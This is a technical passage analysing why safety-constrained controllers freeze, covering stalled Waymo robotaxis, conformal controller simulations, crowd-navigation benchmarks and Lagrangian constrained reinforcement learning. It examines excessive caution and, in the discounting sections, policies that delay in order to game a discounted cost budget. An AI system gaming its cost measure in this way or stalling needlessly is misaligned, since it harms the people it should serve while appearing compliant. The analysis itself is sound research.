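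Waymo's account does not mention a conformal controller, and there is no other public evidence that these cars run one. They are relevant here because their fallback was to stop, and stopping caused problems of its own.

Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped in the middle of junctions, forcing other drivers to swerve round them. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January a Waymo representative told officials that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". He declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Without that number, we cannot calculate a success rate from the 7,000 successful crossings.

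A loss that counts only collisions would miss most of this harm. It would be zero for a car standing in a junction without touching anything, so a bound on this loss could hold even while the car delays a fire engine or an ambulance. In the station exit, by contrast, the loss at rest was above the target and the bound failed.

The number of stopped machines matters too. Suppose, with invented figures, that remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars send 24. After half an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and a new request waits six minutes for an answer. A test with one car on an ordinary day would show a wait of a few seconds. Axios warned that in an earthquake, flood or fire, hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency responders.

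Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Its remedy includes an update that gives the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". Waymo also promised to change its emergency procedures and the training it offers first responders.

### Testing a stop before relying on it

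A designer can measure the loss at rest by parking the machine where it is likely to stop and scoring it with the same loss function the controller will use. If the loss is above the target, stopping cannot serve as the safe action there. The designer can measure how much loss braking adds in separate runs at full speed with an emergency stop partway.

A few trials without a bump are weak evidence that a parked robot is safe. If people bumped into it in 5 percent of trials, 20 trials in a row would still pass without a bump about 36 percent of the time. It would take 59 trials to bring that chance below 5 percent. The trials should be separate visits at different hours, because successive steps within one visit involve the same crowd.

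A good average can mislead, because the theorem requires caution to work in every window of *K* steps. If a robot standing still at a station exit has a loss of 0.10 during a two-hour rush and zero for the rest of the day, its daily average is about 0.008, far below a target of 0.05, but it would still exceed its budget throughout the rush. Evaluations should therefore report results for the busiest and darkest hours separately.

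Recordings of crowds can't show whether people will avoid a stopped robot, because nobody in a recording can react to it. Simulated people can make stopping look safer than it is if they are programmed to always step aside. This part of the check therefore needs real people, with someone supervising the robot nearby. Checking a fleet also requires stopping many machines at once and including blocked exits and delayed ambulances in the loss.

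If stopping fails the test, another action may pass. Waymo's cars pulled over at the end of the evening, which takes them out of the junction but requires some driving first. The station robot could retreat to an alcove. Suppose that takes 30 seconds, or 300 steps, with an average loss of at most 0.10 on the way and none after arrival. The retreat then adds at most 30 units of loss, so the average over a window of *K* = 600 steps is at most 0.05. The theorem applies again, provided the alcove is free whenever the robot needs it.

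## What the robot, conveyor and trading tests showed

The loss bound does not determine how much work a conformal controller does within its budget. Lekeufack and colleagues measured this in three simulations: a robot in a recorded crowd, a conveyor belt and a trading program. Their controller got work done in all three, although in one version of the trading test it would have done better to stop.

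### Crossing a recorded crowd

The robot had to cross a busy area in one video from the Stanford Drone Dataset. At each step it forecast where people would walk and chose the smooth path with the lowest penalty. The penalty increased with distance from the goal and with closeness to the nearest forecast position, and an adjustable weight set how much closeness mattered. The conformal controller raised this weight when the robot was less than two metres from somebody and lowered it when it was further away.

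The test also ran three other planners on the same scene. The aggressive one gave closeness no weight, and the conservative one gave it a large, fixed weight. The third used ACI to build prediction sets with a target hit rate of 99 percent and planned a path around them.

| Planner | Step size η | Time to goal (s) | Collision | Closest approach (m) | Average distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
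| Aggressive | none | 8.567 | yes | 0.16 | 4.06 |
| ACI | 0 | 27.17 | yes | 0.08 | 5.20 |
| ACI | 0.01 | 26.67 | yes | 0.80 | 4.58 |
| ACI | 0.1 | 24.73 | yes | 0.79 | 4.77 |
| Conformal controller | 50 | 20.03 | yes | 0.61 | 3.30 |
| Conformal controller | 100 | 17.40 | no | 1.14 | 3.79 |
| Conformal controller | 500 | 17.33 | no | 1.12 | 3.99 |
| Conformal controller | 1,000 | 16.17 | no | 1.27 | 3.60 |
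| Conservative | none | never arrived | no | 2.27 | 6.29 |

At the three larger step sizes, the conformal controller was the only planner that reached the goal without a collision. Even the slowest of these runs took about 30 percent less time than the fastest ACI run. At a step size of 50, the robot hit someone. Lekeufack and colleagues attribute this to the weight changing too slowly as people came near.

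Every planner in the table met the two-metre target for average distance, even in the five runs with collisions and the one where the robot never arrived. The aggressive planner, which ignored people, kept a larger average distance than any of the conformal runs. The ACI run that passed within eight centimetres of somebody averaged more than five metres. A close pass barely changes the average because it lasts only a moment and the robot spends most of the trip in open space.

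The bound on average loss therefore can't explain why three of the runs avoided a collision. Quick feedback is a better explanation. In those runs, the planner rapidly became more cautious when the robot came closer to somebody than the two-metre target. The robot still spent between a tenth and a quarter of its time within that distance. With a step size of 0.01 or 0.1, the ACI robot spent less than a twentieth of its time that close but still collided.

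A designer who copies this set-up should also stop the weight from falling below zero. The update keeps lowering the weight when the robot is usually more than two metres from everyone, and a negative weight would reward the planner for approaching people.

These results come from one video, one start and one goal, with one run per setting. The three collision-free runs used different settings in the same scene, so they are weak evidence of how often the controller would succeed elsewhere. The targets for ACI and the conformal controller also differed in strictness. ACI's target hit rate of 99 percent requires large prediction sets, and a lower target might have let the ACI robot move faster.

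### Why an infinite prediction set stops the robot

ACI works by adjusting the miss rate that it uses to size the next set. Call this rate α_t. With a target miss rate of 0.01, the update is

α_{t+1} = α_t + η(0.01 − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 if the last set missed the pedestrian and 0 otherwise. Suppose η = 0.1 and α_t starts at 0.01. One miss takes it down to −0.089. A miss rate of zero or less calls for a set that can never miss. The only such set is the entire plane, which leaves the robot no path.

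The infinite set never misses, so α_t rises by 0.001 per step. α_t takes 90 steps to get back above zero, or nine seconds at ten steps a second. Lekeufack and colleagues show this happening after a wrong forecast for a pedestrian who was far away and not in the robot's path.

Something besides infinite sets probably also slowed ACI. The slowest of the three runs used a step size of zero, which keeps α_t at 0.01, so a miss cannot make the next set infinite. Sets with a 99 percent hit rate may be large enough to force long detours.

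### The conveyor belt

In the factory simulation, a robot arm picks items off a belt, and the control variable λ is the belt's speed, from 0 (stopped) to 1 (full speed). A faster belt brings more items but makes each grasp more likely to fail. At speed λ, the arm attempts 10√λ grasps per step on average, and each attempt fails with probability 0.2λ. The loss is the fraction of attempts that fail, and the target is 0.05. The controller is given the target but not the formulas.

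The expected failure rate is 0.2λ, where λ is the belt speed, so it reaches 5 percent at a speed of 0.25. At that speed the arm attempts five grasps per step and succeeds at about 4.75. At a speed of 0.01 it attempts one grasp per step, fails 0.2 percent of the time and succeeds at about 1.0. Both speeds meet the target, but the arm completes only about a fifth as many grasps at the slower speed.

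A conformal controller would not stay at 0.01, because such a low loss makes λ rise. Lekeufack and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times for 2,000 steps each. The controller's average failure rate never exceeded 5 percent, and it performed as well as a controller that knew the formulas and chose the speed with an expected loss of exactly 0.05. By the formulas, that speed gives about 9,500 successful grasps per run, compared with about 2,000 for a belt fixed at 0.01.

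They also tested two algorithms that learn by trying out different speeds. One looked for the speed that gave the most successful grasps. It made more successful grasps than the conformal controller but broke the 5 percent limit. The other looked for the speed with the lowest loss and also broke the limit, because it learned slowly. Faster learning would have kept it within the limit, but only by making it stall, since the loss is lowest at the slowest speed.

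This task suits a conformal controller unusually well. The variable that makes the controller take more risk also brings in more items, so using the loss budget gets work done. The amount of work still depends on how the controller uses that budget. The following figures come from the same formulas and count a stopped step as zero loss.

| Belt speed | Average loss | Successful grasps per step | Share of attempted grasps that fail |
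|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 all the time | 0.05 | 4.75 | 5% |
| Alternating between 0 and 0.5 | 0.05 | 3.18 | 10% |
| Full speed on a quarter of steps, otherwise stopped | 0.05 | 2.00 | 20% |
| 0.01 all the time | 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.2% |

A steady speed works best because failures rise in proportion to speed, while the number of items rises only with the square root of speed. A controller with a large step size, which alternates between stopping and running very fast, would meet the same target with far fewer grasps.

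A stopped belt also makes the loss undefined, because the arm attempts no grasps and none fail, which gives 0/0. This can happen on a moving belt too, whenever no item arrives during a step. According to the formulas, it happens on 0.7 percent of steps at a speed of 0.25 and on 37 percent at a speed of 0.01.

The published definition of the loss doesn't cover empty steps, so a programmer has to choose a value for them. If an empty step counts as 0, λ rises while the belt is stopped and the belt starts again. If it counts as 1, a stopped belt is treated as a total failure and λ stays at 0 for good. A slow belt would also tend towards stopping. At a speed of 0.1, the average loss would be about 0.06, which is above the target, so the controller would slow the belt further. If the controller skipped the update on empty steps, a stopped belt would never receive an update. Only the first choice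 reliably gets the belt moving again, and it does so by assigning the lowest possible loss to a belt that is doing nothing.

### Trading on good and bad forecasts

The trading program makes one decision an hour about a simulated stock over five years of 1,764 trading hours each. A larger λ narrows its forecast interval, so it trades more often. Because the forecasts in this simulation vary as much as the returns, the program trades in roughly a fraction λ of the hours.

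The loss is the money lost in an hour, or zero if the program gained money or did nothing. Losses may total at most 25 percent a year, and gains in other hours do not offset them. An investor who bought and held the stock would gain 8 percent a year on average, but by the formulas their hourly losses would total about 330 percent. To stay within the budget, they could hold the stock for only about one hour in 13.

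Lekeufack and colleagues ran 100 simulations with each of two forecasters. The good one's forecasts had a correlation of 0.1 with the actual returns, while the bad one's had a correlation of −0.05, so they were wrong about the direction slightly more often than right. The conformal controller kept to the loss limit with both. With good forecasts, it earned the second-highest return, behind a greedy program that traded every hour and far exceeded the limit. With bad forecasts, its losses stayed very close to the limit.

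They present these results as graphs. The stated model gives approximate yearly figures, if we assume that λ has settled:

| Strategy | Forecasts | Hours traded | Sum of losses | Net return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | good | 100% | 300% | +67% |
| Conformal controller | good | 10% | 25% | +17% |
| ACI with a 90% hit rate | good | 3% | 7% | +6% |
| Greedy | bad | 100% | 350% | −34% |
| Conformal controller | bad | 7% | 25% | −6% |
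| ACI with a 90% hit rate | bad | 2% | 7% | −2% |
| Never trading | either | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With bad forecasts, the conformal controller did worse than a program that never trades. Hours without a trade raise λ, just as standing still does for the robot, so the controller starts trading again. When bad forecasts make each trade lose more on average, the controller trades less often. But it keeps trading until its losses reach the limit, because the rule does not use net return.

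With the bad forecasts, the controller did the opposite of stalling and used up its loss budget. Doing nothing would have been justified, because no setting of λ makes money with those forecasts. The simulation had no trading fees, and fees would have made the result even worse. ACI used only about a quarter of the loss budget with either forecaster. Because of this excess caution, it missed most of the available profit when the forecasts were good, but lost less money when they were bad.

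### Crowd tests from 2025 and 2026

Other teams have since run much larger crowd tests. Most of these use conformal prediction to draw regions around people, while a separate planner or trained policy decides where the robot goes. They therefore don't test the conformal controller directly, but they show how often robots with conformal safety margins arrive, collide or run out of time.

In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to cross a 12-metre square among 20 people within 50 seconds. A version of ACI drew a disc around each forecast position, and a budget limited how far the robot could intrude into the discs over an episode. Over 1,250 test episodes, the robot reached the goal in 96.93 percent, collided in 2.93 percent and timed out in 0.13 percent. A robot trained without the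 discs or the budget succeeded in 92.67 percent, collided in 7.33 percent and never timed out. Successful trips took the safer robot 17.5 seconds, compared with 12.9 seconds for the other.

Yao and colleagues also varied the cost budget. A tighter budget made the robot slower but rarely kept it from arriving. Lowering the budget from 1.2 to 0.4 cut collisions from 6.24 to 2.80 percent and lengthened the average trip from 13.0 to 18.5 seconds. Timeouts rose from none to 0.24 percent, or three episodes. The researchers recommend the lowest budget at which training still converges, but they report no results below 0.4, so the budget at which this robot would start to freeze is unknown.

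The results for an older planner, the social force planner, show why timeouts should be reported separately. Collision rates alone would favor this planner, even though it usually fails to reach the goal. It treats the goal as pulling the robot and people as pushing it away. In a crowd of simulated people who moved by the same rule, it collided in 6.72 percent of episodes, compared with 7.52 and 8.72 percent for two trained robots. But the trained robots reached the goal more than 91 percent of the time, while the social force planner reached it in 12.08 percent of episodes and timed out in 81.20 percent.

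Yao and colleagues trained their main robot among people who ignored it. They trained another among people who stepped aside, and it did well among such people. When they tested it among people who did not step aside, it collided in 49.52 percent of episodes and timed out in none. Training among cooperative people can therefore produce a robot that collides rather than freezes.

A disc has to grow in every direction to cover errors that mostly lie along one line, such as when a pedestrian speeds up or slows down. In *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, Li, Guo and Li (2026) replaced the discs with ellipses, which covered 60 percent less area and still contained the pedestrian more often. In crowds that moved differently from those in training, success rates were 5.68 to 7.44 percentage points higher than with earlier methods, and collision rates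 were 5.44 to 6.64 points lower. Li and colleagues also measure timeouts separately. Because the two ranges are so close, most of the extra successes probably came from avoiding collisions rather than timeouts.

Not every test separates the two kinds of failure. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, ran 100 simulated trips per setting among people who reacted to the robot. They count a trip as a success if the robot arrives without a collision, and they report no breakdown of the rest. When the robot replanned at every step among ten people, a planner with discs of fixed size succeeded on all 100 trips and took 11.3 seconds on average. A version of ACI that widened its discs whenever the forecast for anybody missed succeeded on 96 and took 13.0 seconds. Its four failures could be four collisions or four robots stuck behind oversized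 discs, and an engineer would fix those problems in opposite ways. (In their table "CR" stands for coverage rate, the share of forecasts that the discs contained, whereas most crowd tests use it for collision rate.)

*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent case of freezing. The study ran ten simulated trips in each of nine settings, with 4, 8 or 12 people walking towards the robot, across its path or in all directions. With eight people walking towards it, a comparison planner that had to stay outside ACI's prediction sets rarely collided, but it took 102 seconds on average and had no successful trips, mostly because it ran out of time. The CoCoNav planner treats its prediction sets as penalties while planning, then checks the finished plan against them. In the same setting, it took 39 seconds and succeeded on nine of ten trips. Across all nine settings, it succeeded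 on at least 80 percent of trips and collided on at most 10 percent.

A separate comparison, with eight people walking in all directions, produced worse collision figures. The table lists them with results from the other tests. Times can be compared only within the same test, because the scenes differ.

| Test | Planner | Success | Collision | Timeout | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Discs and cost budget | 96.93% | 2.93% | 0.13% | 17.5 |
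| Yao and colleagues | Neither | 92.67% | 7.33% | 0.00% | 12.9 |
| Huang and colleagues | Fixed discs | 100% | not separate | not separate | 11.3 |
| Huang and colleagues | ACI, widened after any miss | 96% | not separate | not separate | 13.0 |
| Guo and colleagues | CoCoNav | 100% | 20% | not reported | 28.8 |
| Guo and colleagues | Planner with ACI sets | 20% | 10% | not reported | 58.6 |

In this test, the planner with ACI sets collided half as often as CoCoNav and succeeded a fifth as often. Each planner made perhaps ten trips, so the difference in collisions may be a single trip, but the difference in success is too large to be due to chance.

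CoCoNav's 100 percent success rate and 20 percent collision rate add up to more than 100 because Guo and colleagues count a trip as a success if the robot arrives in time, even if it hit somebody on the way. So we generally can't work out the number of timeouts by subtracting successes and collisions from the total. But in the setting with eight people crossing from the side, CoCoNav succeeded on eight trips out of ten and collided on none, so the other two presumably ran out of time.

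Two crowd tests from outside conformal prediction measure freezing more directly. *TASC* (2026) reports timeouts, which it calls "the standard proxy for freezing", separately from collisions. *HiCrowd* (2026) also reports timeouts separately, and it adds the share of time steps on which the robot's speed is zero. This second measure also detects temporary freezing when the robot still arrives in time.

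## Why constrained reinforcement learning policies freeze

A conformal controller keeps adjusting while the robot works, whereas constrained reinforcement learning adjusts the policy during training and then leaves it fixed. If the trained policy stops in nearly every episode, stopping may be the best the budget allows, training may have missed a better policy, or the formula for total cost may make waiting look safer than it is.

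Suppose a delivery robot can deal with a busy square in three ways. The cost is the number of time steps it spends too close to a person.

| Behaviour | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight across | 10 | 50 |
| Take a detour round the edge | 6 | 20 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

### When stopping is the best policy

With an average budget of 25 per episode, always going straight exceeds the budget. Always taking the detour gives a reward of 6 and leaves 5 units of the budget unused. The best policy mixes the two, going straight in one-sixth of episodes and taking the detour in the rest. Its expected cost is exactly 25 and its expected reward is 6.67.

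No policy can do better, because replacing a stop with a detour gains more per unit of cost (6 for 20 units, or 0.3 per unit) than replacing a detour with a direct crossing (4 for 30 units, or 0.133 per unit). The best policy therefore uses its budget on detours first.

| Budget | Best policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always stop | 0 |
| 1 | Detour on 5% of episodes, otherwise stop | 0.3 |
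| 10 | Detour on half, otherwise stop | 3 |
| 20 | Always detour | 6 |
| 25 | Detour on five in six, otherwise go straight | 6.67 |
| 50 | Always go straight | 10 |

With a safety budget of zero, a robot is justified in always stopping, and better training won't change that. A very small budget is almost as restrictive. With a budget of 1, the best policy crosses in only one episode in 20, so a short test may well show no crossings.

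Real tasks have far more than three behaviours, but engineers can still calculate the best policy if the task is small and they know its transition probabilities. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which uses a variable for each pair of state and action to represent how often the policy visits that state and takes that action. Total reward and total cost are weighted sums of these variables, so standard linear programming finds the optimum. The survey links random mixtures to problems with several constraints, but the robot here needs a random mixture with only one constraint.

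A budget on the expected cost does little to limit the cost of any single episode. The best mixture at a budget of 25 incurs a cost of 50 in one episode out of six. If every episode had to stay within 25, the best policy would be to take the detour every time, for a reward of 6. If every episode had to stay within 10, the robot could only stop, although an average budget of 10 allows a reward of 3. Switching from an average limit to a limit per episode can therefore make freezing the true optimum.

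### Training with a price on cost

A robot that always stops at a budget of 25 is stalling, and the next possible cause to consider is training. The usual method, Lagrangian training, gives cost a weight μ, called the multiplier, and searches for the policy with the highest score, which is reward − μ × cost.

| μ | Go straight | Detour | Stop | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 | Go straight |
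| 0.1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | Go straight |
| 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Detour |
| 0.4 | −10 | −2 | 0 | Stop |

The detour scores highest only when μ is between 0.133 and 0.3, the two exchange rates from before. Below that range the robot goes straight, and above it the robot stops. If the robot never found the detour during training, stopping beats going straight whenever μ is above 0.2.

An experiment on a simulated four-legged robot shows how narrow this range can be. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded the robot for running in a wide circle and assigned a cost to leaving a narrower safe zone. With a fixed penalty of 1 on that cost, the trained policies earned high rewards but incurred enormous costs. With a penalty of 5, they never learned to earn any reward. Staying put may have been the best response to the higher penalty, or the penalty may have suppressed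 movement before the robot learned to run.

Lagrangian training avoids having to guess the price. After each round of training, it compares the policy's cost C_k with the budget d and updates the multiplier:

μ_{k+1} = max(0, μ_k + η(C_k − d))

High cost raises μ, much as high loss lowers λ in the conformal rule, and the same cancelling sum gives a similar bound. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves that the average cost over *K* updates exceeds the budget by at most the growth in μ divided by ηK, apart from a constant for the number of episodes.

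*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* also shows that when training settles, μ can be above zero only if the policy uses its whole budget. A robot that always stops has a cost of 0 against a budget of 25, so μ has to fall to zero. But the proof doesn't guarantee that training settles.

In the example, training may not settle on one policy. At a budget of 25, the right value of μ is 0.133, where going straight and taking the detour score the same. Slightly below that value, the robot goes straight and μ rises by 25η per update. Slightly above it, the robot takes the detour and μ falls by 5η per update. If the policy responds immediately to μ, training alternates between five updates of detours and one of direct crossings. Averaged over training, this is the best mixture, but the engineer deploys only the last policy, which could be either the detour or the direct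 crossing.

### How the multiplier overshoots

Policies rarely respond to the penalty immediately. Suppose η = 0.002, μ starts at zero, and the robot keeps going straight for ten updates before the penalty changes its behaviour.

| Update | Behaviour | Cost minus budget | μ after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go straight | +25 | 0.05 |
| 3 | Go straight | +25 | 0.15 |
| 7 | Go straight | +25 | 0.35 |
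| 10 | Go straight | +25 | 0.50 |
| 11 | Stop | −25 | 0.45 |
| 15 | Stop | −25 | 0.25 |
| 16 | Detour | −5 | 0.24 |

The penalty weight stays in the range where the detour scores highest for only about three updates, too few for the policy to learn the detour. By the time the robot reacts, stopping scores highest. The weight then falls, and after five updates the detour again scores higher than stopping.

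Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the overshoot in terms of control engineering. The multiplier adds up all past gaps between cost and budget, which engineers call integral control. It rises as long as cost is above the budget, so it peaks when cost falls back to the budget. The still-large multiplier then pushes cost lower than necessary. In their tests, cost and multiplier oscillated a quarter of a cycle apart.

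A smaller step size gives the policy more time to learn the detour. With η = 0.0002, the multiplier stays in the range that favors the detour for about 33 updates, but it takes 27 updates to reach that range, and until then the robot crosses at twice its safety budget.

Tight budgets make recovery much slower. With a budget of 5 and η = 0.002, μ rises by 0.09 in each update where the policy crosses directly, but falls by only 0.01 in each update where it stops. Ten updates of crossing directly raise μ to 0.9, and lowering it to 0.3 then takes 60 updates of stopping. With a budget of zero, μ never falls, just as λ never rises with a target loss of zero.

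A high starting multiplier has the same effect as an overshoot. Achiam and colleagues started it at 1,000 in two simple tasks, which kept the robots within budget but could substantially reduce their reward. In the delivery example, μ would need about 20,000 updates to fall from 1,000 to 0.3. When the multiplier started at zero, their four-legged robot stayed roughly within its budget until about iteration 350, mainly because it hadn't yet learned to run. Once it did, its cost rose sharply.

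The scale of the reward matters too. If the designer divides all the rewards in the example by ten, the detour scores highest only when μ is between 0.0133 and 0.03, but the first update takes μ to 0.05, above that range. Stooke and colleagues reduce this sensitivity by rescaling the cost part of each policy update to the same size as the reward part.

Some designers cap the multiplier. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and sets the cap at the largest one before average reward falls to 75 percent of its unpenalised level. During training, the multiplier peaked early, at 25 to 46 percent of the cap on average, and then declined slowly. Such a cap protects against freezing but may be too low to enforce the budget. In the delivery example, the detour earns 60 percent of the unpenalised reward, which is below the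 75 percent threshold, so the cap could be at most 0.133. The robot could then keep going straight, using twice its budget.

### Why a policy can stay frozen

Once the multiplier μ drops below 0.3, the robot should start taking detours. But μ only changes the score used in training, so although moving now scores better, the policy still has to be trained to do it. A conformal controller starts moving again because λ selects the robot's behaviour directly.

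A robot that has learned to stop may no longer try to move. Reinforcement learning estimates the value of an action from episodes that include it, and a policy that stops 99.9 percent of the time provides very few episodes with movement. For a common type of policy that chooses between stopping and the detour, the average training update towards the detour is proportional to p(1 − p), where *p* is the probability of the detour. At p = 0.001, this update is about 250 times smaller than at p = 0.5. The multiplier can therefore fall to zero, so that cost no longer counts against moving, while the robot continues to stop.

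According to *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (Ma, Ji and Gao, 2024), policies tend to get stuck at cautious solutions that meet the constraint but earn little reward. The paper's method starts training with a larger budget and alternates between two stages. One raises reward within the current budget, and the other lowers cost while keeping the reward already reached. Suppose the delivery robot goes straight on half its episodes and stops on the rest, for a reward of 5 and a cost of 25. The second stage can't just make it stop more often, because that would lower the reward. The lowest-cost way to keep a reward of 5 is to take the detour on five episodes in six, which lowers the cost to 16.7. Further steps move the budget towards the intended one.

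Wrong cost estimates can also cause excessive caution. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang et al., 2024) points out that reward estimates can be far off and still useful if they rank the actions correctly. Cost estimates must be accurate in absolute terms, because training compares them with a fixed budget. If the true cost is below the budget but the estimate is above it, μ moves in the wrong direction.

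Suppose training overestimates every cost in the example by 50%, so the detour appears to cost 30. The best policy under these estimates takes the detour in five of every six episodes and stops in the other. It earns 5 instead of 6.67 and leaves a third of the real budget unused. If the estimated cost of stopping is also above 25, the robot freezes completely, because μ rises on every update even while the robot stands still. Updating μ from measured costs avoids this particular failure.

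In tests by Wu and colleagues, a basic method that reused old data made the opposite error, and the robots exceeded their budgets. Its training favoured actions with low estimated costs, including actions whose costs it had underestimated by chance. The researchers then trained several cost networks and used their average estimate plus a margin for disagreement between them. This improved safety, but they acknowledge that it rules out some acceptable policies and may reduce reward. Networks usually disagree most about actions with little data, so a robot that has stopped crossing may keep a high cost estimate for crossing.

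They offset this caution by correcting the penalty weight used in policy updates. When the estimated cost is below the budget, the correction subtracts an amount proportional to the gap. In the example, a robot that has just stopped with μ at 0.5 has a gap of 25. With a correction of 0.01 per unit, the effective weight immediately drops to 0.25, where the detour scores better than stopping.

Ordinary training faults can produce the same low reward. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that multiplying a policy's learning rate by 60 reduced its reward to about zero on a simple navigation task. In another failed run, the cost estimate drifted to about −800, although the true cost had to lie between 0 and 100. Training optimized the policy toward these false negative costs, and reward collapsed. Keeping the estimate at or above zero prevents this.

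The training log helps distinguish these causes. If μ is high but falling while the robot stops, μ has overshot and longer training may be enough. If μ has reached zero and the robot still stops, the policy probably no longer explores other actions. If μ rises while the measured cost is zero, the cost estimate is wrong.

### How discounting rewards delay

Many methods, including the one by Achiam and colleagues, apply the budget to *discounted* cost. A cost *k* steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a delay of 69 steps roughly halves the discounted cost, because 0.99^69 is about 0.5.

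A robot that waits 69 steps and then crosses exactly as before therefore halves its discounted cost. It also halves its discounted reward. The crossing itself is no safer, since the robot comes too close to people for just as many steps. The effect on a direct crossing depends on which totals the designer discounts:

| Discounting applies to | Reward after waiting | Cost after waiting | Within a budget of 25? |
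|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and cost | 5 | 25 | Yes |
| Cost only | 10 | 25 | Yes |
| Reward only | 5 | 50 | No |
| Neither | 10 | 50 | No |

If discounting applies only to cost, waiting and then going straight earns 10, which beats the best mixture without waiting. If it applies to both reward and cost, waiting has the same effect as crossing in only half the episodes. This is worse than the best mixture at a budget of 25, but at a budget of 10, waiting 69 steps before every detour earns 3, the same as the best mixture. At ten steps a second, this robot stands still for about seven seconds in every episode and then spends 20 steps too close to people, twice the number the designer probably intended. If episodes end after 60 steps, it never crosses.

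Discounting can also make a policy freeze gradually. At μ = 0.4, a detour scores −2 if the robot starts it immediately, −1 if it waits 69 steps, and −0.5 if it waits 138, so every extra step of waiting improves the score. When μ later falls to 0.2, an immediate detour would score +2, but a robot that now waits 690 steps would score only about 0.002. Setting off one step earlier would add about 0.00002, which is almost no incentive to move sooner.

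Stooke and colleagues constrained the undiscounted cost per episode, so delaying a crossing did not lower its measured cost. If training uses discounted cost, recalculating the finished policy's cost without discounting shows how much of its apparent safety comes from delay.

### Recomputing the multiplier at each update

Constrained Policy Optimization, which Achiam and colleagues introduced, calculates its multiplier from scratch at each update. It searches policies close to the current one for the one with the highest estimated reward that meets the budget.

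This removes the overshoot caused by past costs. A robot that has stopped is 25 units below its budget, so a small step towards the detour carries no penalty. But the algorithm still estimates rewards from sampled episodes, so it can't bring back a behaviour that the policy no longer tries.

If no nearby policy meets the budget, the algorithm takes a recovery step that lowers cost and ignores reward. For a robot that always goes straight, stopping lowers cost the most, so recovery favours stopping over the detour. Recovery might end near a policy that goes straight half the time and stops half the time, with a reward of 5. Later updates can replace both behaviours with detours if the robot still tries detours.

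In most of their tests, Achiam and colleagues also added to the cost a safety margin equal to the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state. The margin makes up for errors in the method's approximations, but like any deliberate overestimate of cost, it leaves fewer policies to choose from.

### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues keep the running multiplier but make it respond faster. Their method borrows PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative, from engineering:

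μ = max(0, K_P × current gap + K_I × sum of past gaps + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The gap is cost minus budget, and the sum cannot fall below zero. With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the ordinary multiplier.

In the example, with K_I = 0.002, K_P = 0.005 and K_D = 0, the first update raises μ to 0.175, which is within the detour's range. The ordinary rule takes three updates to get there. If the robot still needs ten updates to react, μ reaches 0.625, higher than under the ordinary rule. But once the robot stops, the current gap turns negative and μ drops to 0.325 and then 0.275. After these two updates, the detour beats stopping, whereas the ordinary rule needs five.

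The faster response may also make a policy that reacts immediately stop and start a few times before it settles. When the robot starts taking detours, its gap shrinks from −25 to −5 and μ jumps back to 0.365. The derivative term can make the stopping and starting worse, because it raises μ whenever cost rises, even below the budget.

Increasing the ordinary step size works less well than adding the proportional term. In one task, a step size 100 times larger removed the oscillations in cost but made the multiplier swing between extremes, and the robot earned less reward. The proportional term kept the multiplier steadier and let the robot keep learning the task. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends the control approach by also estimating outside disturbances to cost, and it treats the ordinary and PID rules as special cases.

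### Policies that track the remaining budget

A multiplier applies the same penalty weight in every episode, and the policy usually receives no information about its remaining budget. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining budget to the policy's input at each step. If the budget runs out, a large penalty replaces the normal reward. Because the method needs no multiplier, it avoids the problem of multiplier overshoot.

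The limit now applies to each episode instead of the average, so the robot stops completely at any budget below 20. Even if only one detour in 1,000 accidentally exceeds the budget, a penalty above about 6,000 makes stopping the best choice.

Tracking the budget helps when costs vary during a crossing, because the robot can set off and switch to a safer route if its budget runs low. Sootla and colleagues also show that training with randomly chosen budgets can produce one policy for a range of budgets. Episodes with large budgets may then keep the robot practising crossings that it would give up under a small budget. However, once the robot exceeds its budget, every action receives the same penalty for the rest of the episode, so it has no incentive to finish the crossing.

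The method can also encourage delay. When costs are discounted, it divides the remaining budget by the safety discount factor at every step. At a factor of 0.99, if a robot waits 69 steps, its budget grows from 25 to 50, which is enough for it to go straight. The reward has a separate discount factor, so waiting may reduce the robot's return very little. A safety discount factor closer to 1 weakens the effect.

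### The multiplier's switching behaviour

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) considers training that calculates the exact best multiplier for the current policy instead of adjusting it gradually. This multiplier jumps from zero to its maximum as soon as cost exceeds the budget, even when the cost estimates are perfect. With a maximum of 10, the delivery robot's multiplier would be either 0 or 10. Going straight scores highest at 0 and stopping scores highest at 10, so the detour never would.

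The method makes the penalty on cost rise smoothly instead of jumping. It adds the policy's average cost to a second average cost that gives more weight to high-scoring episodes, and the penalty becomes positive when this sum exceeds the budget. If all episodes have about the same cost, the penalty starts when the average cost passes half the budget. The setting β controls how steeply the penalty rises.

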